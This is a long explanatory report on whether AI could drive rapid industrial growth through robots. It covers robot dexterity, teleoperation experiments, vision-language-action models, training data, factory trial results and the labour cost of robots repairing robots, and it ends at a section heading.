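In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that hardware is not the bottleneck. He assumes an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. Such an AI could learn to operate robots much as people learn to operate excavators, and it could do useful work without very good hands.

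His evidence comes from people who work with crude hands. Since the late 1940s, operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators. Others have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. Some people who have lost an arm use a *split hook*, two rigid fingers that open and close when the wearer pulls on a cable. The hook gives its users essentially no sense of touch, yet they farm, weld and work in construction.

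Binder also cites experiments with anaesthetised fingertips, the same kind of evidence Brooks relies on. People with numb fingertips grip too hard and fumble, but they can still lift a glass filled to the brim without spilling it, and the woman in Brooks's video did eventually light her match.

The comparison with split hooks makes robots look somewhat more capable than they are. Many hook users still have one natural hand, and they can feel the tension of the cable through their shoulder. They may also have chosen or adapted their jobs to suit the hook. A commenter on Brooks's essay raised the similar case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity fell far short of what factory work or nursing requires, and that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the jobs.

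That reply narrows the disagreement. Brooks is attacking the idea that a humanoid could step into any human job without changes to the work, while Binder accepts such changes. Brooks also has in mind a robot controlled by software trained on today's data, whereas Binder has in mind a controller about as intelligent as a person. They still disagree about how far intelligence can make up for a poor hand.

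### Letting a person control the robot

*Teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, is the natural way to test what a robot's body can do. The person supplies the intelligence, so if they can do a job through the robot, its body is good enough for that job. Failure is harder to interpret, because operators usually see through cameras, feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, and may have had only an hour of practice. Teleoperation therefore gives a minimum estimate of what the body can do.

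The most relevant test, reported in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), took place on a construction site. Two people used a virtual-reality headset and foot pedals to control a Unitree G1, a small humanoid with five-fingered hands. They succeeded every time at making it pick up a tool, walk about four metres and put the tool in a bin. This took 72 seconds on average, 18 times as long as the 4 seconds it took by hand, and much of the delay came from walking and getting into position. Painting a sheet of paper with a roller took only three times as long as by hand, but 20% of attempts failed, mostly because the robot didn't grip the roller firmly. Its motors also overheated in long sessions. The exact ratios could easily change, since the test had only two operators, who each made ten attempts per task.

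Zhou and colleagues ran a larger experiment that also separates the body from the controls. Operators did ten household tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping salt, 40 times each with every method. The robot arms used a two-finger gripper for four of the tasks and a five-fingered hand for the other six. Only the controls changed:

| Method | Success rate | Time compared with bare hands |
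|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 99% | 1 |
| Virtual-reality controls | 77% | 6 to 17 times as long |
| Matching control arms | 82% | 5 to 12 times as long |
| Control arms with force feedback | 90% | 4 to 10 times as long |
| Control arms with learned assistance | 98.5% | 4 to 9 times as long |

The learned assistance came from software trained on successful and failed attempts. It pushed gently against the operator's hand when a movement was likely to go wrong. With that help, the same arms and hands became nearly as reliable as a person, so poor control caused most of the failures, at least on these tasks. The robots were still slow, however, and the tasks were all light, with nothing as demanding as loosening a rusted bolt.

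Results are similar for finer work. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), novices and experienced operators used the same robot hand to fit a gear into place, and succeeded in 28% and 80% of attempts respectively. When software corrected the contact forces, the rates rose to 44% and 90%. Practice can also improve speed. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) found that people took about three times as long to move eye-surgery instruments by remote control as by hand, but the gap shrank by about 27 seconds with each of the four attempts.

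These results favour Binder on whether current bodies can do the work and Brooks on whether they can do it at human speed. An AI might close some of the remaining gap, since it could practise for thousands of hours and read the robot's sensors directly, but nobody knows how much. Even a slow robot can be useful if it works around the clock. At a fifth of human speed, it would do about 34 hours of human work a week if it never stopped for charging or repairs.

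### Changing the work to suit the robot

One way to work around a robot's weak fingers is to mount tools on its wrists, so the fingers don't have to hold them. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, July 2026) reported that a teleoperated humanoid with surgical instruments mounted this way had removed gallbladders from two live pigs. The surgeon worked from a console, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery*.

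Factories can do the same with grinders, welding torches and screwdrivers. An automatic screwdriver can detect a crooked screw from the way the turning force changes, which replaces a worker's sense of touch with a single measurement. Designers can also change the product. A factory that seals a joint with a peel-and-stick gasket could have a robot apply a bead of sealant instead, and parts with locating pins line up without anyone feeling for the right position. Brooks says this kind of change has already happened in online retail, where soft packaging and the suction cups that lift it have developed together, and suction is now the easiest way to pick up such parcels.

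These methods work best in a new factory, where one designer can choose the product, the machines and the layout. They also suit new power plants and data centres, since a supplier can build and test a whole electrical room in a factory and deliver it as a unit. If a module slides out whole, a robot can remove it and leave the difficult part of the repair to be done at a workbench. The methods help much less with existing equipment, because adding new fittings to an old machine may require a person with good manual skills.

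### Which jobs need fine touch

Binder sorted the tasks in the industries that an automated economy would need, using a US government database of occupations, to estimate how much of the work needs hands. About a third of the tasks require movement and manual dexterity. Half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors in uncontrolled conditions, and 18% is maintenance and repair. The estimate depends on his own classification, but it suggests that maintenance and repair, the hardest category, is only about 6% of all the labour.

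Much of the manual work needs strength and accurate positioning more than touch. Examples include driving a haul truck, carrying wafers, pouring a concrete floor, bolting together a steel frame and replacing a server that slides out on rails. Starting a screw or joining a pipe takes some control of force, but a sensor in the tool or wrist is often enough for that when the robot has a clear view.

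Fine touch matters most when a worker can't see what their fingers are doing. Binder gives the examples of connectors behind flanges and fasteners inside cabinets. Cables are also difficult to handle because they bend in ways that are hard to predict. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but people still do nearly all the work of arranging them into the bundles that go into cars and machinery.

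Binder guesses that an attempt to automate everything today would fail on a few percent of tasks, mainly handling loose cables and working by touch where the robot can't see. He expects people to keep doing those tasks while engineers find ways around them. Relying on people for these tasks may still allow rapid industrial growth, but a self-sufficient AI would have to redesign the work to eliminate them or have hands whose touch sensors last much longer than a few thousand grasps.

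## Robot foundation models: how one network learns many physical tasks

Industrial robot arms surpassed human arms in strength and precision more than half a century ago, yet people still do most of the repairs. Binder attributes this to control. The arms couldn't perceive their surroundings, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. That is worthwhile for a weld a robot will repeat a million times, but rarely for a repair.

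A *robot foundation model* could spare engineers most of this programming. It is a neural network that learns from data on many tasks, and often many types of robot, and can control a robot in jobs that nobody programmed individually. The best-known kind is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

### From camera images to movements

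*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence in unusual detail. The model takes in images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. It also receives earlier frames, spaced one second apart, which give it a short memory. Its other inputs are the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "peel vegetables", and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler".

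A *vision-language model* then turns all this into long lists of numbers. Physical Intelligence started from Google's Gemma 3, which has about four billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Gemma had already learned to connect images with words, so it didn't need robot data to learn what a peeler looks like.

A smaller network, the *action expert*, uses the encoded information to produce an *action chunk*, a sequence of 50 small steps that lasts one second on most of the company's robots. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers for each step, or 700 for the whole chunk. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a new chunk based on newer images, so it can react if the peeler slips.

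Some models produce movements the way a language model produces text, one *token* at a time from a fixed vocabulary. That can be slow when a chunk contains hundreds of numbers. The humanoid maker Figure also considers tokens hard to scale to a body with many joints, and Figure's *Helix* describes a model that avoids them. π0.7 uses tokens only to train the vision-language part. Its action expert uses *flow matching*, which produces the whole chunk together.

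Flow matching solves a problem that arises when robots learn by copying people. If half the people in the training data reached around a mug on the left and half on the right, a network that has to give one best answer will tend to average the two movements and knock the mug over. With flow matching, the network learns to turn random numbers into a plausible movement, and different random numbers can lead to different movements.

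In the standard version, the training software takes a real action chunk *a* and a list of random numbers *ε* of the same length. It picks a number *τ* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real movement. The network receives x, τ and the encoded images and instruction, *o*. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the real movement, which is a − ε. If *v* is its prediction, training reduces the average of

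‖v(x, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

which is the squared error. For example, if the real value for one joint is 10 and the noise is 2, the right answer is 8, wherever x lies between them. A working robot has no real movement to copy, so the software starts from fresh noise and moves it in the direction the network predicts. π0.7 does this in five steps, each time adding a fifth of v to x, and the result is the next action chunk.

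### Slow planners and fast controllers

Keeping a humanoid on its feet requires corrections every few milliseconds, and a large network runs too slowly to make them. Developers therefore split the work among networks that run at different speeds. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* describes three layers in Figure's Helix 02 model. The slowest interprets commands such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it" and puts the necessary actions in order. The middle layer uses data from cameras and fingertip sensors to turn those actions into full-body movements 200 times a second. The fastest handles balance and contact forces 1,000 times a second. It learned from over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

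π0.7 can also use a planner, which breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". Those words don't explain how to hold the handle. A separate image generator can therefore draw what the cameras should show when the step is nearly done, and the action expert uses the picture as a target. The robot keeps moving while the generator works on the next one. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, has a similar division between a reasoning model that plans and a VLA that moves the robot.

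### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, they were trained on trillions of tokens, while the datasets available for robots are much smaller. Exame's *Figure paga pessoas para dobrar roupa e lavar louça* (2026) points out that there is no public archive of how a hand adjusts its grip when a coffee cup is heavier than expected.

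Teleoperation gives the most direct data, because it records both what the robot sensed and what a skilled operator made it do. But every hour of data takes an hour of the operator's time and an hour on a robot. Figure hires "pilots" to guide its humanoids in shifts of up to eight hours, sometimes at night.

Videos of people are much cheaper. In August 2026 Figure launched Index, an app that pays people to film themselves cooking, folding laundry and doing other everyday work. By early September it had collected 16 million videos from 108 countries and paid $15 million, or less than a dollar per video. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its model GR00T 2 partly on 100,000 hours of first-person video. A person has been awake for about that long by their late teens, but has also had a sense of touch throughout. Brooks objected to learning from video because it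 doesn't capture touch.

Videos also show human arms, which have different proportions and joints from a robot's. Physical Intelligence found that this difference matters less as a model trains on more varied robot data. Without such training, the model represented human and robot movements completely separately, but the representations overlapped more as the training increased, and the model did better on tests of new situations. Human video therefore seems to help a model get more out of robot data, but not to replace that data.

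In simulation, developers can train thousands of robots in parallel, and a dropped part costs nothing. But simulations lack some of the real world's complexity, and the Stanford review describes calibrating them as costly. Cables and cloth have been particularly hard to simulate, though Docca reports that NVIDIA's simulator can now model both. Investors haven't settled on one approach. Days after Figure launched Index, a start-up called Antioch raised $32 million to develop simulation as a cheaper alternative.

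Robots can also learn from their own trials, including the failures. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on many attempts by earlier models, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot works, the software sets these labels to fast, top quality and no mistakes. To test the labels, the team trained versions on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its laundry data, and on all of it. With labels, performance kept improving as worse data was added, but without them, more data could make the model worse. A fleet of robots working in industry would produce enormous amounts of mediocre data, and a company could use it without sorting out the good attempts first.

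### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure published one of the more careful tests of human data in September 2026. It tried its new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules for success. For example, a robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. A folded towel's four corners had to meet within about an inch. Partial success received no credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

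Figure compared two versions with the same design and the same task-specific training, which it had carried out elsewhere. One began that training with random parameters, while the other had first learned from Index. The counts come from Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*:

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
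| Tidying up toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives the first total as 9%. Either way, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and Index was the only difference between the two versions. The result also counts against Brooks's doubts about learning from video, at least for toys and cloth, where squeezing slightly too hard does little damage.

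The jump from 5% to 40% is less impressive than it looks, though. If a robot has the same independent chance of success with each of 14 toys, a 40% success rate for the whole room implies about 94% per toy, and a 5% rate implies about 81%. Because the robot must succeed with every toy, a moderate improvement per toy becomes an eightfold improvement for the room. The comparison was also fairly easy to win, because the weaker version had learned only from the task-specific data. A version that started from an existing vision-language model, as Helix 02 did, would have been a harder test. Figure did report that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on one task with half as much task-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

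Helix 2.5 is also less general than the headline suggests, because Figure made a separate version of the network for each of the three tasks. The company cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### New tasks and new bodies

Physical Intelligence tested a single network, π0.7, on many tasks. Without further training for any individual task, it roughly matched specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and it was faster at the laundry and boxes. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, but it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. Ai and colleagues admit that "new" is hard to define, because the training data is so large that it may contain similar movements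 under a different label.

In its most striking test, π0.7 folded a shirt using a pair of industrial arms that had never folded laundry. Its folding data came from cheap arms that were much smaller and lighter. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience and were making their first attempts with the same industrial arms. Operators of the small arms had tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped it from directly above, which better suited the shape of the large arms.

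The operators would probably have improved with practice, so the test doesn't show that π0.7 is as good as a person who knows the robot. But it suggests that a company could teach skills on cheap arms and transfer them to strong ones, where demonstrations cost far more.

NVIDIA's results for GR00T 2, published in November 2026, show how much a few demonstrations can help. Without any demonstrations of the specific task, the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once, which is a lenient standard. It succeeded 71% of the time on average with one demonstration per task, and 95% with five. If that held for industrial work, people could prepare robots for a thousand maintenance tasks with 5,000 demonstrations. But the 50 tasks may be much easier than maintenance, and a 5% failure rate could be disastrous when a robot is working on an expensive machine.

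### Whether more data keeps helping

Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting movements by a predictable amount. The company used the models trained on less data to forecast the error of the one trained on the most, before training it. Infobae reports that the forecast missed by 0.54% of the total variation. The result is encouraging, but it covers only three doublings, and a lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into more success at tasks such as folding towels.

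The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less harm.

Network size may be another limit. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that smaller models stop absorbing new data after a while, an effect the company calls ossification. Researchers had seen this in language models with around ten million parameters, but Generalist AI saw it in robot models with around a billion. Physical skills may therefore require a much larger network to keep benefiting from more data. Larger networks run more slowly, which is a problem when a robot must react quickly, for example to catch a falling part.

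### Language models that write robot code

By November 2026, the two highest-ranked systems for controlling robots were general-purpose language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into a single rating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Both language models control a robot by writing code for it.

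Playground measures progress by the odds that the leading system outscores π0, its top-rated system in October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026, and reached roughly 100 to 1. Systems made no measurable progress on tasks requiring precision in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds on them rose 21-fold in the next three months.

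However, the ratings are relative, and π0 is two years old. On one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. These figures seem to include failed attempts, because Playground calculates that a model with a 90% success rate and no other improvement would need about 3 minutes and $12 per success. Even then, controlling the robot would cost around $240 an hour, eight times the $30 an hour that Binder uses for a human worker.

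Playground estimates that the leading system would reach that 90% within a year if progress continued at the pace seen since September, but only about a quarter of the tasks at the slower two-year rate. The faster projection is fragile because most of the recent gain came from two models released within eight days of each other, and dedicated robot models are still improving at roughly the slower rate.

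Results were less impressive on another new benchmark, Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026. It starts with ten scenes from real workplaces, with jobs such as making milk tea and working a till. Astra and Fable both scored zero on controlling the robot, according to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The two results are compatible, since the best system in a ranking can still fail every task in a hard enough test.

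### From kitchens to factories

The tests of π0.7 and Helix 2.5 mostly used household tasks, which cover some of the difficulties of industrial work better than others. Robots now cope reasonably well with new objects and new rooms. They also correct some of their own mistakes, as when Helix 2.5 stepped back to get a better position and walked around a bed to fix a fold. But a stripped bolt or a scratched wafer is harder to fix than a badly folded towel, which the robot can just fold again. A robot that learns to keep trying may therefore do well in a home but cause expensive damage in a chip factory.

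Long tasks are still a weakness. π0.7 failed when told only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task that was not in its robot data, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. Physical Intelligence then used those spoken instructions to train a planner to replace the person, and the robot did about as well. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements. A technician or a capable AI might similarly be able to talk a robot through a repair once and have it remember the steps. In March 2026 the company also announced a memory system for tasks that last more than ten minutes, though many repairs take hours.

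Companies have begun testing these models in industry but have published few success rates. Docca reports that Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, is applying GR00T 2 to server production and that Siemens is evaluating it for several industrial uses. MicroAGI is using it to make a robot arm swap Ethernet cables, which is close to the work of a data-centre technician. Market Business News reports that BMW had already used an earlier Figure humanoid in a ten-month pilot to position sheet-metal parts for welding. This was real factory work, but the robot repeated the same movement. None of these trials involved a mine or an unexpected machine breakdown.

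### From remote work to robot work

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, partly because some of those jobs require physical reasoning. A mechanical engineer has to predict how physical parts will behave, and an animator has to reason about bodies in space. To do every remote job, an AI would also need to control things in real time and keep learning on the job. Binder thinks a robot's controller needs these same skills, so the AI would lack only a body.

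An AI that could do every remote job could by definition control robots, because teleoperating a robot is a remote job. But robot control might be among the last remote jobs an AI learns. AI could replace accountants, programmers and lawyers years earlier, since none of them has to react within a fraction of a second when an object slips. Robot operators also rely on a lifetime of handling objects, and very little of that experience exists as data.

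Playground's results suggest that general ability helps a model control robots, but that specific training may matter too. Across 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the leading models are far better with robots than their coding scores predict, and Playground believes their developers trained them specifically for it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at coding than Gemini 4 Argon but only slightly better with robots. So an AI that mastered office work might still need a good deal of robot training.

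But an AI wouldn't have to move every joint itself. It could plan slowly and leave the quick reactions to a smaller network, as in Helix 02. GR00T 2 already lets AI agents run its skills in sequence and recover from errors. An AI that was good at research could also train new controllers. Physical Intelligence has a method that improves a robot's speed at precise tasks with only a few hours of data. This seems to be the best answer to the worry about reaction times, and it makes Binder's conclusion plausible even if the AI is too slow to teleoperate a robot.

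Learning physical tasks would still take time. An AI can write a thousand programs in parallel on a data centre's chips, but a few hours of practice on a real pump occupies a robot and a pump for that long. Simulation can shorten this for tasks it models well. For the worn, dirty and undocumented machines that most need repair, an AI would have to practise on the machines themselves, so the number of robots it already had would limit how quickly it could learn.

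## Reliability and repair: how long robots work before they need help

A robot that has learned to repair a pump can still stop working for two reasons. It may botch a task, such as by dropping a part or jamming it in a fixture, and then someone has to fix the problem and restart the robot. Or one of its own parts, such as a motor, cable or finger tendon, may break, and then it needs a spare and someone who can fit it. Better software can prevent most botched tasks and might slow wear by making the robot move more gently, but it can't stop a gearbox from eventually wearing out.

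The *mean time between failures*, or MTBF, is the average operating time before a machine breaks down or needs help. *Availability*, A, is the share of all hours in which the machine is able to work:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + time to repair)

A robot that runs for 1,000 hours and is then out of action for a day has an availability of 97.7%. If it has to wait a week for a spare part, the figure falls to 85.6%.

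### How small error rates add up

A robot that tries to load a part into a machine every 37.5 seconds and succeeds 98% of the time would fail about twice an hour, or 46 times a day if it worked around the clock. If every failure stops the robot and a person nearby can fix each one in two minutes, the robot is available 94% of the time. If help takes half an hour, it is available only 51% of the time. At a success rate of 99.99%, the same robot would fail about once every 104 hours, and waiting half an hour for help would hardly reduce its availability.

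Error rates can fall quickly. According to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), the success rate of a Xiaomi humanoid that supplies nuts on a car production line rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% four months later, compared with about 99% for people. Its failure rate fell almost fivefold but is still about twice that of a person. On two newer tasks, sorting flexible console panels and putting away empty containers, it succeeded 90% of the time. Chip.pl points out that nobody outside the company knows how often people had to step in, or how long they took.

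Further improvement may be harder. Thomas Brown, an engineering director at the electronics manufacturer Jabil, told Buntz (2026, *The 2 a.m. problem*) that making something work 80% of the time is straightforward, but that reaching 99.9% is exponentially more difficult.

Errors also compound over a long job, as they did with the toys in Figure's home tests. If a repair has 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the repair without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it does so 99.5% of the time. The real figures should be better when a robot can correct its own mistakes.

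### Evidence from three factories

Three factory trials give some idea of how humanoids perform outside the laboratory.

| Factory | Robots | Running time | Work done | Success rate | How often people stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZhaoFeng, wheel bearings | 15 Kuavo | about 1,000 hours | over 60,000 parts | above 98% | Not published |
| BMW Spartanburg, cars | Figure 02, number not published | over 1,250 hours | over 90,000 parts | Not published | Not published |
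| Longcheer, tablet computers | 8 AgiBot G2 | over 64 hours | 64,828 tasks | 99.99% | One case described, no total |

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese manufacturer, uses humanoid robots from Leju Robotics to load and unload parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robots couldn't hold the parts steadily when they arrived and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. They now cope with oil stains, changing light and people walking past, but they take 35 to 40 seconds for a job that a skilled worker does in about 15.

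The 1,000 hours must be the total for the whole fleet. If each of the 15 robots had worked that long at that speed, together they would have handled over 1.4 million parts. Each robot therefore averaged only about 67 hours in a year, which is far too little to show how quickly its joints wear out. City News Service says the robots' mean time between failures has met the required standard, but it doesn't give the standard or the result, or say who measured the success rate.

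Figure's sheet-metal pilot ran for eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the company's targets for the robots: place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, take at most 84 seconds per cycle, and need no human interventions during a shift. Figure measured the robots' performance itself, and Assembly Magazine notes that the company didn't share how well they met these targets.

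According to the published totals, the robots handled 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, that is 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at 84 seconds each. The average cycle instead took about two and a half minutes. The extra time might have come from pauses in the production line, slow early weeks or trouble with the robots. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* adds that carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons of humans and humanoids, so it is hard to judge the robots' speed relative to people from these totals.

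BMW was satisfied enough to continue with Figure's next model, Figure 03. According to Vedomosti, it arrived at the plant in June 2026 to sort mixed parts into trolleys in the right order. That job varies more than placing the same three parts all day.

The Chinese company AgiBot let the public watch a six-day trial in June 2026 in which its robots put tablets into testing machines at a Longcheer factory. The success rate that AgiBot (2026) reported, shown in the table, implies about six failures, or roughly one for every 80 hours that a robot worked. In *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, Zhang (2026) describes one of these failures. A robot lost contact with the test equipment and two tablets ended up stacked, so a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later.

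This is the most impressive result of the three, but it took a lot of human work. The robots had been at the factory since December, and engineers had fixed about 60 problems, including misread sensors that made robots collide. The first workstation took about four months to set up and later ones took one to two weeks, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). China Daily also says the trial ran around the clock, but Zhang reports shifts from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which fits the total of 64 hours. Staff therefore had 13 hours each night to service the robots.

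CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in April without an error, but a robot that failed once in 760 tasks on average would still have a 5% chance of a perfect run that long. AgiBot's figures from an earlier period at the same factory are more useful. The company reported more than 140 hours of operation with less than 4% of the time lost to stoppages, which suggests an availability of at least 96% on a production line with technicians nearby.

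Elsewhere, 98% is more typical. Vedomosti gives that figure for Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit in warehouses and 96% for Apptronik's Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz. It also describes a ten-hour contest in May 2026 in which a Figure robot handled 12,732 parcels and a person who stopped for lunch handled 12,924. A reporter who watched five minutes of the broadcast saw the robot misplace two parcels. At its average speed, it would have handled about 106 in that time, so its error rate was perhaps 2%, though the sample is tiny.

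### How long the parts last

No company appears to have published a measured mean time between failures (MTBF) for a humanoid. Agility could probably calculate one, since its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to The Robot Report. The company plans for its next model to be available up to 22 hours a day. Its co-founder Jonathan Hurst told Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes* that a robot has to stay available and keep up its pace long enough to repay the customer, which a few weeks of successful demonstrations can't show.

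The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's draft standard *Testing and Evaluation of Mean Time Between Failures for Humanoid Robots* (2025) proposes a minimum MTBF of 1,000 hours, which gives an idea of what the industry is aiming for. The standard weights failures by severity, counting the loss of a main component as one failure, damage to an ordinary component as half and a trivial fault as a fifth. It also counts tasks that fail because the robot's neural network made a bad decision, so the measure reflects more than hardware reliability.

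Under the test plan that the draft recommends for most cases, a group of robots would have to work a combined 1,610 hours without any counted failure. BMW's 1,250 hours would have been too short to pass even with no failures. Figure names the forearm, which fits three joints into a small space that gets hot, as the most common hardware failure. In Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

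Even a robot that met the 1,000-hour target would break down about every six weeks if it worked nonstop. Mature industrial arms do much better, though perhaps not as well as their makers claim. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, lists manufacturers' MTBF claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours and doubts them. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* used seven years of maintenance records from a car plant and found that a robot's chance of running 10,000 hours without a failure ranged from 15% to 62%. The study assumed a constant failure rate, under which

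chance of lasting t hours = e^(−t/MTBF)

so the MTBF ranged from about 5,300 to 21,000 hours. The best robots in the plant lasted only about half as long between failures as the lowest of the manufacturers' claims.

Humanoids have a built-in disadvantage because they have so many joints. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* argues that a humanoid with about 200 degrees of freedom can't match the uptime of an arm with six, however good its components are. Most humanoids have far fewer than 200, but the same reasoning applies. If any broken joint stops the robot and all joints are equally reliable, ten times as many joints means a tenth of the MTBF. A humanoid with 60 joints as good as those in the car plant's arms would have an MTBF of 530 to 2,100 hours. The Shanghai target falls within that range, so it looks achievable but not easy, especially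 since finger joints are more delicate than those of an industrial arm.

Much of the wear is predictable. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), gearboxes wear down over millions of movements, constant changes of direction damage motor bearings, and cables crack where they bend. Robot controllers already record force, speed and position in every cycle, but most plants ignore this data and run their robots until something fails between scheduled services. An AI could analyse those records and replace a gearbox before it broke. Engineers can also make the parts tougher. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. At one bend every five seconds, that would be just over three years of continuous work.

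Lighter loads greatly reduce wear. Doubling the load on one common type of robot gearbox makes it wear eight times as fast, according to the Shanghai draft's formula. Hexagon's humanoid AEON can lift 15 kg briefly but only 8 kg continuously, according to eWeek's *Volvo's Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*. AEON also shows that batteries needn't be a serious obstacle. Vedomosti cites a McKinsey estimate that most humanoids run for only two to four hours per charge, but AEON runs for five and can then swap its battery automatically in a minute.

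### When robots have to repair robots

Brown also asked robot makers what happens when a robot breaks down at 2 a.m. Today a technician comes, or the robot waits until morning. In a fleet without people, another robot would have to do the repair, and the fleet would lose the hours that second robot spent on it.

Suppose a robot works M hours on average between breakdowns. Each attempt at a repair takes r hours of robot labour, including finding the fault, and succeeds with probability q. If robots repeat failed attempts until one works, the average repair takes r/q hours. Making the spare part takes another p hours of robot labour, counting everything from the mine to the finished part. The repair gives the fleet M more hours of work, so the fleet can keep itself going only if

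r/q + p < M

Dividing the left side by M gives the share of all working hours that goes into repairs. The remaining hours have to cover all other work, including power plants, chip factories and replacements for robots that are beyond repair.

For a worked case, take a repair that a technician could do in 4 hours. In the teleoperation tests described earlier, robots often took around five times as long as a person, so let r be 20 hours. If half of all attempts fail, the average repair takes 40 hours. The table shows the share of the fleet's work that repairs would take up, with two guesses for the labour in a spare part:

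| Working hours between breakdowns | Spare part takes 20 hours | Spare part takes 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 14% |
| 168 (one week) | 36% | 83% |
| 100 | 60% | 140% |

If robots work 1,000 hours between breakdowns, the fleet easily meets the condition, even though its robots are slow and get half their repairs wrong. If they work only 100 hours and their parts take a lot of labour to make, each breakdown uses up more work than the repair recovers, so the fleet shrinks until it stops. A robot that breaks down every week might be viable or nearly useless, depending on how much labour its parts take.

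Hands could be the most expensive parts. The Wuji hand costs $16,000, which would buy about 530 hours of human labour at $30 an hour. If it wore out after 300,000 grasps, it would last about 3,100 hours at the pace of the loading robot above. Replacing one such hand could then take labour equal to 17% of the robot's working time. Mass production should make hands cheaper, but robots that work more slowly than people would need more hours to make each one.

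Having enough labour for repairs won't keep the fleet running if there is an essential part it can't make. A million robots that worked nonstop and each broke down once every 1,000 hours would need nearly nine million repairs a year. At one part per repair, a stockpile of ten million spare parts would last just over a year, even if it held exactly the right mixture. Robots could then take working parts from broken ones, but the fleet would shrink. To keep running indefinitely, it would need its own factories for every essential part, including the chips in the motor controllers.

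### Starship, Waymo and the cheap fleet

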